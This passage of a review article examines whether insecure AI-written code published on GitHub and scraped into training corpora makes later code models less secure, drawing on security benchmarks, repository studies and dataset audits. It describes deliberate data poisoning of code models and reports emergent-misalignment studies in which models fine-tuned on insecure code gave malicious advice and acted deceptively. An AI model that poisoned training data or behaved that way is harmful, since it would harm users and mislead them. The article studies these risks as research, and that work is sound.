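# Insecure AI-generated code in the training data of future models

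## The feedback loop that CSET described

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn to write software from large collections of existing code, much of it public. Programmers now use these models to write new code, and they publish some of it on the same websites where AI developers gather training data. Some of this AI-written code is insecure, meaning it has a weakness an attacker might be able to exploit. If enough insecure code ends up in the training data of later models, those models may write insecure code more often than they otherwise would.

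Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) raised this possibility in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. They sort the risks of AI code generation into three groups: insecure output, attacks on the models themselves, and downstream effects. The loop is one of the downstream effects, and they give it a few paragraphs. Software engineering researchers Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023) also warn of "a vicious cycle" in the February 2025 version of *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, in which flawed output goes back into training and produces more flawed output.

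### Where code models get their training data

A code model is an AI model that produces code in response to a request in ordinary language or a piece of unfinished code. Some specialize in programming, such as Meta's Code Llama, while others, such as OpenAI's GPT series, also write other kinds of text. Developers train all of them on a collection of text and code called a training corpus. Much of that code comes from public repositories, which store the files of software projects online. GitHub is the best-known host.

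*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI's Codex model was made by fine-tuning GPT, or training it further, on code from GitHub. Codex powered the first version of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Anyone can inspect some training datasets, such as The Stack, which covers 358 programming languages, and The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of mostly ordinary text that includes 95 gigabytes from GitHub. Many developers disclose far less about their training data. Ji and colleagues say they are speculating when they attribute most training code to open-source repositories.

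People wrote nearly all the code in the earliest training corpora, and plenty of it was insecure. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad, Tan and colleagues (2021) were certain that Copilot had learned from exploitable code because it was trained on so much unvetted material. Insecure training data therefore predates AI-written code, and the feedback loop concerns what AI-written code adds to it.

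### The claim and its hedges

Ji and colleagues argue that as programmers rely more on AI tools, the share of AI-written code will grow. If the tools make different mistakes from people, the mix of flaws will shift, and new kinds of flaw may become common. Future collections of public code will then contain more AI-written material than the first ones did. They briefly mention research on model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that can follow when models train repeatedly on model output. But they describe the effect of today's AI-written code on future models as "currently unknown", and they expect only that later models will have "a different set of patterns" to learn from. Those patterns could be less secure, more secure, or insecure in new ways.

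In the later passage on policy and further research, CSET writes that insecure output may end up in open-source repositories, serve as training data and make future models more insecure. It adds that this may be hard to trace and measure without transparency about training data. The conclusion repeats the warning, again using "may" and "could". CSET does not estimate how large the effect would be or how quickly it would appear, so the loop is best read as a hypothesis that CSET considers worth investigating.

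CSET calls this a "negative feedback loop", meaning that its consequences are bad. The term can mislead, because engineers use it for a process that counteracts a change, as a thermostat does. They call a process that reinforces itself positive feedback, which is what CSET describes.

AI-written code that reaches a training corpus raises the share of insecure code only if it is insecure more often than the rest of the corpus. If one in ten human-written files is insecure, and one in ten AI-written files is too, adding the AI-written files leaves the share unchanged, and a model that imitates the corpus faithfully will produce insecure code at the same rate. Even then, a model can do worse than its corpus if training magnifies the flaws in it. Code review, repairs and the screening of training data are forms of negative feedback, which counteracts such increases.

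### Accidental contamination and deliberate poisoning

Nobody in the CSET loop intends harm. A programmer accepts a flawed suggestion and publishes it, and a developer of AI models later collects it along with millions of other files. Ji and colleagues treat data poisoning separately, as an attack on models. In a poisoning attack, somebody plants material in the training data to produce a particular behavior, such as making a model more likely to import a malicious software package. Both problems can arise through public repositories, because an attacker can publish bad code there as easily as a careless programmer can.

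The success rate of a deliberate poisoning attack gives little idea of what accidental contamination would do. In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023) replaced safe code with insecure code in a small part of a fine-tuning dataset. The resulting models produced insecure code on the targeted requests, while the general correctness of their output stayed the same. This shows that a code model can learn to write insecure code from examples. But an attacker chooses which flaw to plant and concentrates the examples where they will have the most effect, whereas accidental flaws are of many types, are scattered through the corpus, and usually appear alongside correct versions of the same operation.

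### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and code checkers

Any test of the loop has to count insecure code, and most studies do this using terms from two public lists. One is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of mistake. *New to CWE*, a guide from MITRE, the US nonprofit that maintains the list, defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to introducing vulnerabilities. Its example is CWE-798, the use of hard-coded credentials, in which a programmer writes a password directly into the source code, where an administrator cannot change it.

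NIST, the US standards agency, describes Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) in *CVEs and the NVD Process* as a dictionary of vulnerabilities identified in specific code bases, such as an application or an open library. Fasold's *Know Your Weakest Link* distinguishes CVE from CWE on the ground that CVE instances are demonstrably exploitable. A CVE entry also starts with somebody reporting a problem, so insecure code in a repository that nobody has examined will have no CVE number, though it can still enter a training corpus. For this reason, a count of CWE weaknesses is usually a better measure of insecure code in training data than a count of CVE entries, though it includes many flaws that no attacker could use.

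Researchers commonly find weaknesses by static analysis, which means checking code with a program that reads it without running it. NIST's glossary defines *static code analyzer* in essentially the same way. The method is practical for large collections of code, but Fu and colleagues note that it is imprecise, and they ran several tools over the same code partly to avoid missing weaknesses. Because tools check for different weaknesses, percentages from different studies can rarely be compared directly.

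### The experiment in the brief

Ji and colleagues also ran their own experiment, giving five models the same 67 requests for C programs. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, and small versions of Code Llama, WizardCoder and Mistral that the team could run on its own virtual machines. All five were available in early 2024 and are now well behind the state of the art.

The requests came from *LLMSecEval*, a dataset by Tony, Mutas and colleagues (2023). Pearce and colleagues had earlier written unfinished programs in which a dangerous weakness was likely to appear, and had asked Copilot to complete them. Tony and colleagues took 162 of the completed programs, had Codex describe each one in English, and edited the descriptions by hand, removing any mention of a vulnerability. That left 150 prompts, of which 67 derive from C programs. One is a request for code that reads a value from the command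 line and adds 1,000 to it, which can easily cause an integer overflow, where a result is too large for the space set aside for it. The prompts do not resemble ordinary programming work, and the researchers do not claim that they do.

To judge the answers, Ji and colleagues used ESBMC, a checker that goes further than most static analysis. Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) explain the method in *How secure is AI-generated Code*. The checker translates a program into a logical formula that is true exactly when the program starts in a permitted state, each step follows from the one before, and the program breaks a safety rule within a set number of steps, for example by reading past the end of an array. A solver then searches for values that make the formula true. Any it finds form a counterexample, a specific run in which the program breaks the rule. If none exist, the program is free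 of that error within that number of steps. The method gives fewer false alarms than pattern-matching tools, but it needs a lot of computing power and generally cannot detect flaws such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query.

About 48% of the snippets failed verification, and CSET counts these as insecure. About 30% passed. The rest did not compile, caused an error in the checker or ran out of time. Every model produced buggy code on at least 40% of the prompts. The most common bugs were memory errors, to which C is especially prone. GPT-3.5 had the most snippets that passed, ahead of the more capable GPT-4. Only 19% of Code Llama's snippets passed, and it gave no usable code for five of the prompts.

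CSET calls its 48% result "a rough upper bound" on the insecure code that models write with minimal intervention, because its prompts were designed to elicit bugs. But Tihanyi and colleagues gave nine models neutral prompts, asking for C programs on random topics such as a QR code reader, and ESBMC still found violations in 62% of 310,531 programs. They had discarded programs that did not compile, which the CSET total includes. Among programs on which the checker reached a verdict, the failure rate was roughly 62% for CSET and 88% for the larger study. Programs in the larger study averaged 86 lines, and longer programs have more room for errors, but the comparison still makes it hard to treat 48% as a ceiling, even for C.

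Not every violation is a serious vulnerability. When Tihanyi and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a program that adds two numbers, ESBMC flagged three problems in it. Whether anyone could attack such a program depends on where it runs and who supplies the numbers.

The experiment's scope is the more important limit on what it shows about the feedback loop. It tests whether models write insecure code, but the CSET team did not publish any of the snippets as part of a software project, trace any into a training corpus, or train a model on them.

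### Four steps, and the evidence each one needs

The loop needs four things to happen in order:

1. A model writes insecure code.
2. Somebody publishes the code, and it stays public.
3. A developer collects it into a training corpus.
4. The next model becomes less secure than it would otherwise have been.

Laboratory tests like CSET's are the right kind of evidence about whether models write insecure code, though they are more informative when the tasks resemble real work. Model-written code often replaces code that a person would have written, so the important number is the difference between the two, and measuring it requires a human baseline. Ji and colleagues cite studies with conflicting results. In one user study, students with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than students without one, while other studies found no significant difference.

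Showing that insecure AI-generated code gets published requires evidence from repositories, because a flawed suggestion may never leave the programmer's screen or may go into a company's private code. According to CSET, most AI-generated code in professional settings probably passes through some built-in testing and security evaluation. Researchers have to find the code that survives, check it, and follow it over time to see whether anyone repairs or deletes it. The main obstacle is establishing where code came from. Fu and colleagues point out that source files carry no signature to show that Copilot wrote them, so researchers can study only the AI-written code they can recognize.

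Whether that code then enters a training corpus depends on which repositories AI companies copy, when they copy them, and what they discard. A developer that followed CSET's advice to remove known vulnerable code would weaken the loop at this point. Direct evidence of the loop would require access to a corpus in which AI-written files are identified. Outsiders have neither the access nor the labels for closed models, which is why CSET's remark about transparency matters so much to the rest of its argument.

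The effect on the next model is the hardest to establish, because it requires knowing how that model would have turned out without the insecure AI-written code. A proper test would train two models that differ only in how much of this code they have seen, then give both the same security tests. Comparing this year's model with last year's is not enough, since developers change the size of the model, the training method and the data all at once. The brief cites weaker evidence, a 2022 study by Siddiq and colleagues. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) reports that the researchers ran two static analysis tools over three training sets and over the output of code models, and concluded that security flaws in the training data had carried over into the generated code. This supports the idea that models inherit flaws from their training data, but it does not isolate the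 contribution of AI-written code.

Ji and colleagues end their policy discussion with seven questions for future research. Two bear directly on the loop: how buggy or insecure the training data of code models is, and how reliably models will replicate the patterns in it. Training data does much damage only if it contains a lot of insecure code and models often reproduce that code. Both questions also apply to code that people wrote, so to study the loop, researchers also need to know how much of the insecure code in public repositories came from a model.

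## How much insecure AI-written code reaches public repositories

Researchers have measured how often models write insecure code, how much of their output people publish, and how long the flaws remain. These measurements come from different samples, so multiplying them gives a rough estimate at best.

### How often current models write insecure code

Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), a press release from July, reports that AI models passed the company's security tests 56% of the time on average. On the other 44% of tasks, the models wrote code with a known weakness. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 11 models in that round, at 68%, and six of the others scored between 50% and 53%. Veracode sells tools that find and repair insecure code, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, but it has described its method in enough detail for readers to interpret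 the numbers.

For its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), Veracode gave each model 80 tasks, five for every combination of four programming languages and four kinds of weakness. In each task, the model had to complete a function from a comment describing what it should do. Every task had both a secure and an insecure solution, and the prompts never mentioned security. Veracode then checked the answers with its own static analysis tool.

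These tests use tasks where a particular mistake is easy to make. A lot of everyday code sorts lists, formats dates or moves buttons around a screen, and cannot contain any of the four weaknesses. The 44% is therefore a failure rate on risky tasks, much like the 48% in CSET's experiment, and the share of all AI-written code that is insecure is probably much lower. Veracode also tested the models without the agents, scanners and human reviewers that might catch a flaw before anyone publishes the code. But the four weaknesses are a small part of the CWE catalogue, so code that passes may still be insecure in some other way.

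In October, Veracode (2026) reported an average score of 62%, which it called the first meaningful gain since 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol shared the top score of 73%. The company compared this with a previous high of 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier, so the top score has risen by only one point since then.

The rise in the average is also hard to interpret. Veracode described the July figure as an average over more than 100 models tested since the program began. The October figure matches the mean score of the 18 models in that round, according to a check by the blogger Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*. Strong new models can raise such an average without any older model improving. The scores for each weakness, which Vonk also collected for July and October, have barely moved:

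| Pass rate | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Simple average of the four | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| Published overall average | 55% | 56% | 62% |

With the same number of tasks for each weakness, the simple average should match the published one. It was six points lower in the spring and about twelve points lower by October. Vonk could not reconcile the October numbers either, and suggested that Veracode might weight the categories in a way it has not published.

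The differences between the rows are more informative. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker's text run as code in another visitor's browser, and the fix is often a single substitution, such as using `textContent` instead of `innerHTML` in JavaScript. A model can learn this substitution from recent examples. Log injection, in which an attacker's input forges entries in a program's log, has no standard replacement, as Vonk points out. To prevent it, a programmer has to follow the input through several functions and clean it before it reaches the log.

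Veracode's results suggest that newer models write only slightly more secure code, if at all. Since 2023, the share of generated code with correct syntax has risen from about 50% to 95%, while the security pass rate has stayed between 45% and 55%. In the July results, models that reason before answering had a pass rate of 56%, compared with 51% for the rest. But reasoning models also tend to be newer, so other changes may account for some or all of the difference.

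### Counting AI-written code on GitHub

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions that US contributors added to GitHub projects by December 2024. Their estimates were 24.3% for Germany and 11.7% for China. In the US, people who had just joined GitHub used AI for 41% of their code, compared with 28% for the most experienced users.

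The estimate comes from a classifier, a model trained to tell AI-written functions from human ones. For the human examples, Daniotti and colleagues mostly used functions from 2018, before capable code models existed. They then had one language model describe each function in English and a second write a new function from the description, which gave them pairs that do the same job. On functions it had not seen, the classifier had an AUC of 0.964, which means that when given one AI-written and one human-written function, it rates the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time. They applied the classifier to 31 million functions.

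Since then, coding agents have spread. These AI tools can edit a project and save the result themselves as a commit, GitHub's unit for recording changes. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an index of more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents. Some agents commit under their own bot accounts. Others add a line to the commit message or a tag to the developer's name, and some leave only a settings file in the project.

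The number of AI-written commits found depends heavily on the search method. A search for the bot account of Anthropic's Claude Code found 28,154 commits, only 3.3% of the 850,157 that Khosravani and Mockus counted once they included commits whose messages credit Claude. The larger number is still a minimum, because a developer can use the tool without leaving either trace. GitHub Copilot's use is even harder to count. In the December 2024 data, its settings file appeared in 92,276 projects, but fewer than 0.5% of commits showed any sign of Copilot.

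Khosravani and Mockus counted about 75,000 commits in December 2024 from all the agents they could detect, and more than 320,000 a month in later data. Some of that growth is because the index covers more repositories in each edition.

### Why detectors mislead

A detector that recognizes AI-written code by its style could in principle find commits that aren't labeled as AI-written. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, tried this on eight well-known projects with DetectCodeGPT, which inserts extra spaces and line breaks into code and measures how much this lowers the probability that a language model assigns to it. The probability usually falls more for AI-written code than for human-written code.

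In Go-github, a library that Google maintains, DetectCodeGPT labeled 82.16% of the code as likely AI-written in October 2021, when GitHub Copilot had only just appeared. By 2025 the figure had fallen to 69.62%, although AI use had grown greatly. Ji, Wang and colleagues warn against reading the early figures as evidence of AI use, and suggest false positives and repetitive code among the possible causes. They sorted samples of the flagged Go-github code by purpose and found that 61.6% were tests, which tend to repeat the same structure many times and so are predictable whether a person or an AI writes them.

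The same tool flagged 10.79% of the bugs that the researchers took from the US National Vulnerability Database. It raised so many false alarms elsewhere that this figure cannot be used to estimate how many known vulnerabilities AI has caused.

A detector should find almost no AI-written code from before 2021 before anyone relies on its later figures. The classifier that Daniotti and colleagues built does better on this check, since their estimate for the US in 2020 is 0%. But they trained it to recognize code from the models of its time, and it may miss code from newer ones.

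### How long the flaws last

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, avoided the problem by studying only commits that openly record the use of AI. They collected 302,579 of these from 6,299 GitHub repositories, covering GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin. They ran static analysis on the files each commit changed, comparing the versions from just before and just after the commit. They attributed an issue to the commit only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed. They then checked whether the issue was still present in the latest version of the project.

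The scans found 484,366 problems, but 89.3% were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without making it insecure. Security issues made up 4.7%, or 22,687, and came from 5,142 commits, which is 1.7% of the commits in the study. The most common was path traversal, with 8,677 cases, in which a program builds a file path that an attacker might be able to direct outside the intended folder. Liu and colleagues count risky patterns whether or not an attacker could use them today. When they checked a sample of problems of all types by hand, about 86% were real.

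Several differences help explain the gap between 1.7% of commits and Veracode's 44% of tasks. Most commits don't involve a database query or a log, and in a real project somebody may correct the code before committing it. The two scanners also check for different things, and a commit can range from one line to thousands.

Of the problems found, 22.7% were still there in the latest version of the code. This is the study's best-known result, but it combines all types of problems, most of which are code smells. The survival rate for security issues alone could easily be higher or lower. Maintainers have more reason to fix security issues, but they may not notice them because a program with a security hole usually runs perfectly well. Liu and colleagues describe both issues that were fixed and issues that remained. In a Microsoft project called data-formulator, Copilot wrote a database query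 that was open to SQL injection, and a maintainer removed it after several weeks. In another project, Devin wrote a web request with no time limit in December 2024, which can leave a program waiting forever. The request was still there when the researchers checked.

Age made little difference to whether a problem survived. Of the problems less than three months old, 21.3% survived, compared with 22.8% of those more than nine months old. This suggests that most problems that disappear do so early and the rest tend to stay, although the age groups come from different periods and partly from different projects. The study counts a problem as gone even if somebody just deleted the file. The reason hardly matters for a future training corpus, but an AI developer who copied the repository before the deletion still has the flawed version.

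These findings all come from fairly prominent software. Liu and colleagues found 587,118 candidate repositories and kept the 12,770 (about 2%) that had at least 100 stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like. The rest include many personal projects that probably get less review, and nobody has tracked the flaws in those on the same scale. If the 1.7% rate held for all the agent commits that Khosravani and Mockus counted, more than 5,000 commits a month would add at least one security issue to public code. The true number could be several times higher, because much AI use leaves no trace.

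### Whether AI-written code is worse than the code it replaces

The loop needs AI-written code to be insecure more often than the human code it replaces, and a short formula shows how much the difference matters. Suppose that people write insecure code at a rate *h*, that AI does so at a rate *m*, and that AI writes a share *a* of new code. The insecure share of new code is then

*h* + *a*(*m* − *h*).

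If AI writes 30% of the code and its code is insecure 50% more often than human code, the insecure share of all code rises by 15%. If AI code is insecure less often than human code, the share falls. Neither Veracode's tests nor the GitHub scans include a human baseline, so they provide estimates of the insecure rate for AI code (*m*) but not for human code (*h*).

Liu and colleagues deliberately left out a comparison with human-written code. Developers often use AI without recording it, so supposedly human commits would include an unknown amount of AI-written code, which would hide some or all of any real difference. Code from before 2021 would avoid this problem, but programmers have changed their languages and frameworks since then, and the comparison would also reflect those changes.

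A better design follows the same projects before and after they adopt an AI tool and compares them with similar projects that do not. Liu and colleagues report that He and colleagues studied 807 repositories that had adopted Cursor and found a lasting increase in the complexity of the code. Complex code is harder to review, but complexity is not a measure of security. The user studies that CSET cited measured security directly, but their results conflicted. So it is still unclear whether *m* is larger than *h*, let alone by how much.

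Models may also reproduce outdated, insecure coding practices. In Veracode's spring tests, their pass rate was 29% in Java and at least 57% in each of the other languages. Veracode suggests, but has not tested, that the models learned from millions of lines of Java that predate modern security practice. If that is right, AI tools are reintroducing flaws that people once wrote but a good Java programmer would now avoid.

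### Repairs by AI

AI also removes flaws from public code, which works against the loop. CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis* describes Anthropic's February 2026 release, in limited preview, of Claude Code Security, a tool that scans a codebase for vulnerabilities and recommends fixes. Justin Cappos, a professor who helped develop the format of a US government contest for such tools, thinks they have done better than expected at finding and patching complex vulnerabilities. But he warns in NYU's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection* that AI-generated bug reports include "a lot of junk". Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and sorting through false reports takes time they could spend on real ones.

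Ordinary coding assistants also fix security issues. In hysteria2, a project with more than 1,000 stars, Copilot wrote a line that passed a command to the system shell, which could let an attacker run their own commands if outside input ever reached it. A developer later removed the risk with Copilot's help. Across the whole dataset, Liu and colleagues found that AI-authored commits introduced 22,687 security issues, about 1.5 times as many as they fixed. That implies roughly 15,000 fixes, some of which will have been to code that AI wrote earlier. The commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced.

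By this count, everyday AI use adds security issues to public code faster than it removes them. But the researchers collected their data only up to March 2026, a month after Claude Code Security appeared, so the count includes few of the fixes that dedicated repair tools might make.

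## Insecure code in training data, and ways to filter it out

An insecure commit on GitHub affects later models only if an AI developer copies it into a training corpus. AI-written code enters a corpus in two ways. Developers copy files in bulk from public repositories, including any AI-written files, which are usually unlabeled. They also ask models to write training examples. Both kinds of code count as synthetic data, but code that a developer requested is much easier to check than code that somebody else published.

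Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) used such checks in *Secure-Instruct*. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write programs with a particular CWE weakness, and kept only the 475 of 1,560 programs in which two static analysis tools both found it. The models then wrote five repairs for each program, and another round of checks left 856 pairs of insecure and repaired code. A developer can also run generated code against tests. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers, notes that this gives no general check on the files used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, because many have no tests.

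### Audits of training data

Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, audited The Stack v2, a public training dataset with nearly 583 million distinct files. Git, the system that records changes in most public projects, identifies each version of a file by a fingerprint computed from its contents. The researchers looked up these fingerprints in an index of more than 26 billion file versions to see whether any public project had later changed a file, and whether the message attached to the change mentioned a bug or a CVE number.

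Each percentage they report is a share of the previous group. In a sample of one in every 128 files, 17.3% had a newer version. Of those, 17.3% (the match is a coincidence) had received a bug fix, and 2.36% of those fixes cited a CVE. So about 3% of all the sampled files had a known bug fix, and about 0.07% had a fix for a listed vulnerability.

Jahanshahi and Mockus then searched all 87.2 million files in a cleaned version of the dataset. They found 19,944 files, about one in 4,400, whose later versions fixed a known vulnerability. The fixes named 6,947 different CVEs. The file count includes some harmless files, because the method treats every file changed in such a fix as vulnerable, even if it only contains documentation. The method also misses any fix whose message leaves out the CVE number, and every flaw that nobody has reported.

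Half of the newer versions date from June 2020 or earlier, before GitHub Copilot appeared. People therefore wrote at least half of the outdated files, and probably most of the others. The audit shows that known flaws remain in a well-documented dataset after cleaning, but it gives little evidence of how many of those flaws came from AI.

Scanners flag far more code than CVE records do. *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) ran the scanner Semgrep on Python functions from the original version of The Stack. *Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Alalfi, 2025) ran another scanner, Bandit, on part of CodeSearchNet, an older collection of code from GitHub.

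| Audit | Material | Sign of insecure code | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jahanshahi and Mockus | 87.2 million files | A later fix that cites a CVE | 0.02% |
| Improta and colleagues | 4.4 million Python functions | A Semgrep security warning | About 1% |
| Xia and Alalfi | 113,811 Python functions | Any Bandit warning | 6.1% |

Some of the gap between the two scanners' results comes from how they classify problems. Bandit treats a web request with no time limit as a security issue, while Semgrep's rules put it under best practice. Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the functions for quality problems of any kind.

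### Whether models learn the flaws

Improta and colleagues also ran the most informative test of whether insecure training code causes insecure output. They fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters, on all 4.4 million functions, and another on the 4.16 million left after they removed everything that Semgrep had flagged or could not parse. Each copy then wrote functions from the same 551,641 short descriptions. In one case, when asked to hash a vehicle's listing number, the copy trained on all the functions used MD5, an outdated algorithm, and the copy trained on the filtered set used the safer SHA-256.

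The study's headline result is that the share of functions with any quality issue fell from 5.85% to 2.16%, but most of these issues concerned maintainability or good practice. The published breakdown implies that security issues fell by 45%, from about 5,030 to 2,760. The cleaning did not measurably harm the model's general ability. The two models solved 51% and 50% of the problems on a standard programming test.

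The design is strong because both models went through the same fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can affect security even when the data contains no code. In *SoK*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two models on online comments and found that harmless comments raised the rate of flagged code by 16%, and toxic ones by 34%. Researchers who only compared a model before and after fine-tuning could therefore blame insecure code for a change that almost any new data would cause.

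But Improta and colleagues used Semgrep both to clean the data and to grade the results, so any flaw that Semgrep cannot detect would have stayed in the training data and gone uncounted in the output. Both models started from the same pretraining on 2 trillion tokens (small pieces of text), which probably explains many of the 2,760 issues that remained. Cleaning the whole corpus before pretraining might have a larger effect, but the experiment did not measure how much larger.

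There was little sign that training magnified the security flaws. About 1% of the functions in the full dataset had a security issue, as did at most 0.9% of the functions written by the model trained on it. In the poisoning experiments by Cotroneo and colleagues, by contrast, insecure output grew faster than the share of insecure examples, but those datasets had fewer than 700 functions.

Xia and Alalfi tried a similar comparison on a smaller scale. They trained one CodeT5 model on the full set and another on the same set without the 6,965 functions that Bandit had flagged, then gave both models five prompts. On three prompts, neither model produced code coherent enough to judge, and one answer repeated the same pair of checks 48 times. On another, both wrote secure code. The models differed only on the remaining prompt, which asked for a database lookup. The model trained on the full set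 inserted the username directly into the query, which allows SQL injection, while the other used placeholders, the standard defense. Neither query would have run without corrections. Xia and Alalfi call their evidence "weak", which is fair because it rests on one prompt.

Another way to look for an effect is to check whether models reproduce a flaw that is widespread online. Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, chose a short piece of JavaScript that serves files from a public folder. It is open to path traversal, which lets a visitor read private files elsewhere on the machine. The code has circulated on programming websites since about 2010. The researchers attacked test copies of GitHub projects and confirmed that 1,756 were vulnerable.

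They then asked several chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and three modes of Copilot, to write such a server without third-party libraries. The code was vulnerable in 76 of 80 answers, and in 56 of 80 when the request specified a secure server. These chatbots are now old, and the researchers inferred, but did not test, that training data was the cause. The simplest way to write the program is also insecure, so a model might write it that way without having learned this example. *Broken by Default* (2026) makes a similar inference about C programs that fail to check the size of a memory request. Most public C code omits the check too, and telling the models to include it had no measurable effect.

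Wu and colleagues found that putting insecure code in a prompt had little effect on how often models wrote insecure code. They showed six models 200 functions with known vulnerabilities and asked for similar code. This raised the rate of flaws by only 1.0% to 5.5% compared with showing the repaired versions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result is not direct evidence about training on insecure code, because a prompt does not change a model's parameters. About 45% of the answers were vulnerable anyway, which Wu and colleagues think reflects patterns the models had already learned.

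The wider literature offers less evidence than it appears to. The review by He and colleagues lists ten papers that link vulnerable training code to insecure output, but their kinds of evidence differ widely. One is the audit by Jahanshahi and Mockus, who say they assumed an effect on models and did not test it. In another, researchers planted malicious examples in the training data of a model that designs hardware. The experiment by Improta and colleagues is not among the ten because He and colleagues classify it under correctness.

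These studies make it likely that insecure training code leads to insecure output, and the DeepSeek-Coder experiment measures the effect for one small model and one language. None of them separates AI-written training code from human-written code. There is no obvious reason why a model would learn a flaw differently if an AI wrote it, but that is still an inference.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on insecure code can also change how a model behaves outside programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes the original finding, in which models trained to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it began to give malicious advice and act deceptively in unrelated conversations. Training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, did not have this effect.

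In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four models. They asked each model eight open-ended questions many times and had GPT-4o score how aligned the answers were from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1's score fell from 93 to 42 after training on insecure code but was 94 after training on secure code. The difference was smaller for Alibaba's Qwen3, whose score fell from 93 to 61 with insecure code and to 82 with secure code.

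The datasets in these experiments differ from a scraped corpus in ways that probably matter a great deal. Every example shows an assistant giving a user insecure code without a warning. The same kind of code did no such harm when it was presented as teaching material, so the apparent bad faith seems to matter more than the flaw itself. In a public repository, insecure code is a small share of the total and does not appear as an assistant's reply. The experiments also start from models that have already had safety training, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that some of the change may come from forgetting that training. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument by Minder and colleagues that narrow datasets are an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and that researchers should mix in harmless data.

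Mixing insecure code with harmless data helps less than it first appears to. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time even when 90% of its fine-tuning data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversation. But the misaligned answers returned when the model received background instructions related to coding, and they were more common in models trained on more insecure code. Ordinary scraped code is unlikely to have such a strong effect, though tests without a coding context could miss a milder one.

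### Ways to filter a corpus

The most direct filter is a security scan. In a hypothetical corpus of 100,000 functions, 6,000 (6%) are insecure. A scan that catches half of the insecure functions and wrongly rejects 5% of the others would remove 3,000 insecure functions and 4,700 secure ones. Of the remaining 92,300 functions, 3,000 (3.25%) would be insecure.

The scan nearly halves the insecure share, but 61% of the code it removes is secure. These losses are unlikely to be spread evenly. Scanners look for risky operations such as database queries and system commands, so the filter may remove good examples of the tasks where a model most needs them. The remaining flaws will mostly be types the scanner cannot recognize, so a second scan with the same tool would not find them.

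Better scanners exist. According to the review by He and colleagues, researchers manually checked the detector in a test suite called CyberSecEval and found that 96% of its warnings were correct and that it caught 79% of the insecure patterns. A scanner with those rates would leave the invented corpus about 1.3% insecure. But the rates apply only to the patterns covered by the detector's 189 rules, and a real corpus contains many others.

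Jahanshahi and Mockus prefer to replace old files with their repaired versions. This keeps the task in the corpus and gives the model a better solution to learn from. It also updates abandoned copies, because a fix made in one project can replace the same file collected from another. They estimate that about 101 million files in the full dataset have newer versions, and 9 million in the cleaned one. They expect updates to improve the code overall, though an update can introduce new bugs.

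Replacement works only after somebody has found the flaw and fixed it, so it is less useful against recent AI-written code, which people have had less time to repair. A developer would have to repeat the process regularly, and would still miss flaws in projects that nobody maintains.

A cut-off date would exclude AI-written code more completely, because a corpus of code published before 2021 would contain almost none of it. The corpus would still contain all the insecure code people had written by then, without their later repairs. A model trained on it would also know nothing of newer software. The review by He and colleagues cites a test in the Rust programming language where models solved 56.1% of tasks that used features introduced before their training data ended, and 32.5% of tasks that used later features. A cut-off therefore makes more sense for a research comparison than for a commercial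 coding model.

Labels showing which code AI wrote would let a developer keep other recent code while excluding the AI-written code or checking it more strictly. For now, these labels depend on tools and programmers disclosing AI use, and detectors that guess from style make too many errors to label the rest. Even basic records of where code came from are poor. In The Stack v2, about 15% of files had appeared in more than one project, and the dataset attributed two-thirds of these to a project other than the one where they first appeared. File fingerprints can trace only exact copies, because any edit changes the fingerprint.

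Even good labels would not make the corpus safer if AI-written code turns out to be no less secure than human code. Their main use may be in letting researchers compare models trained with and without AI-written code.

### Correcting the model after pretraining

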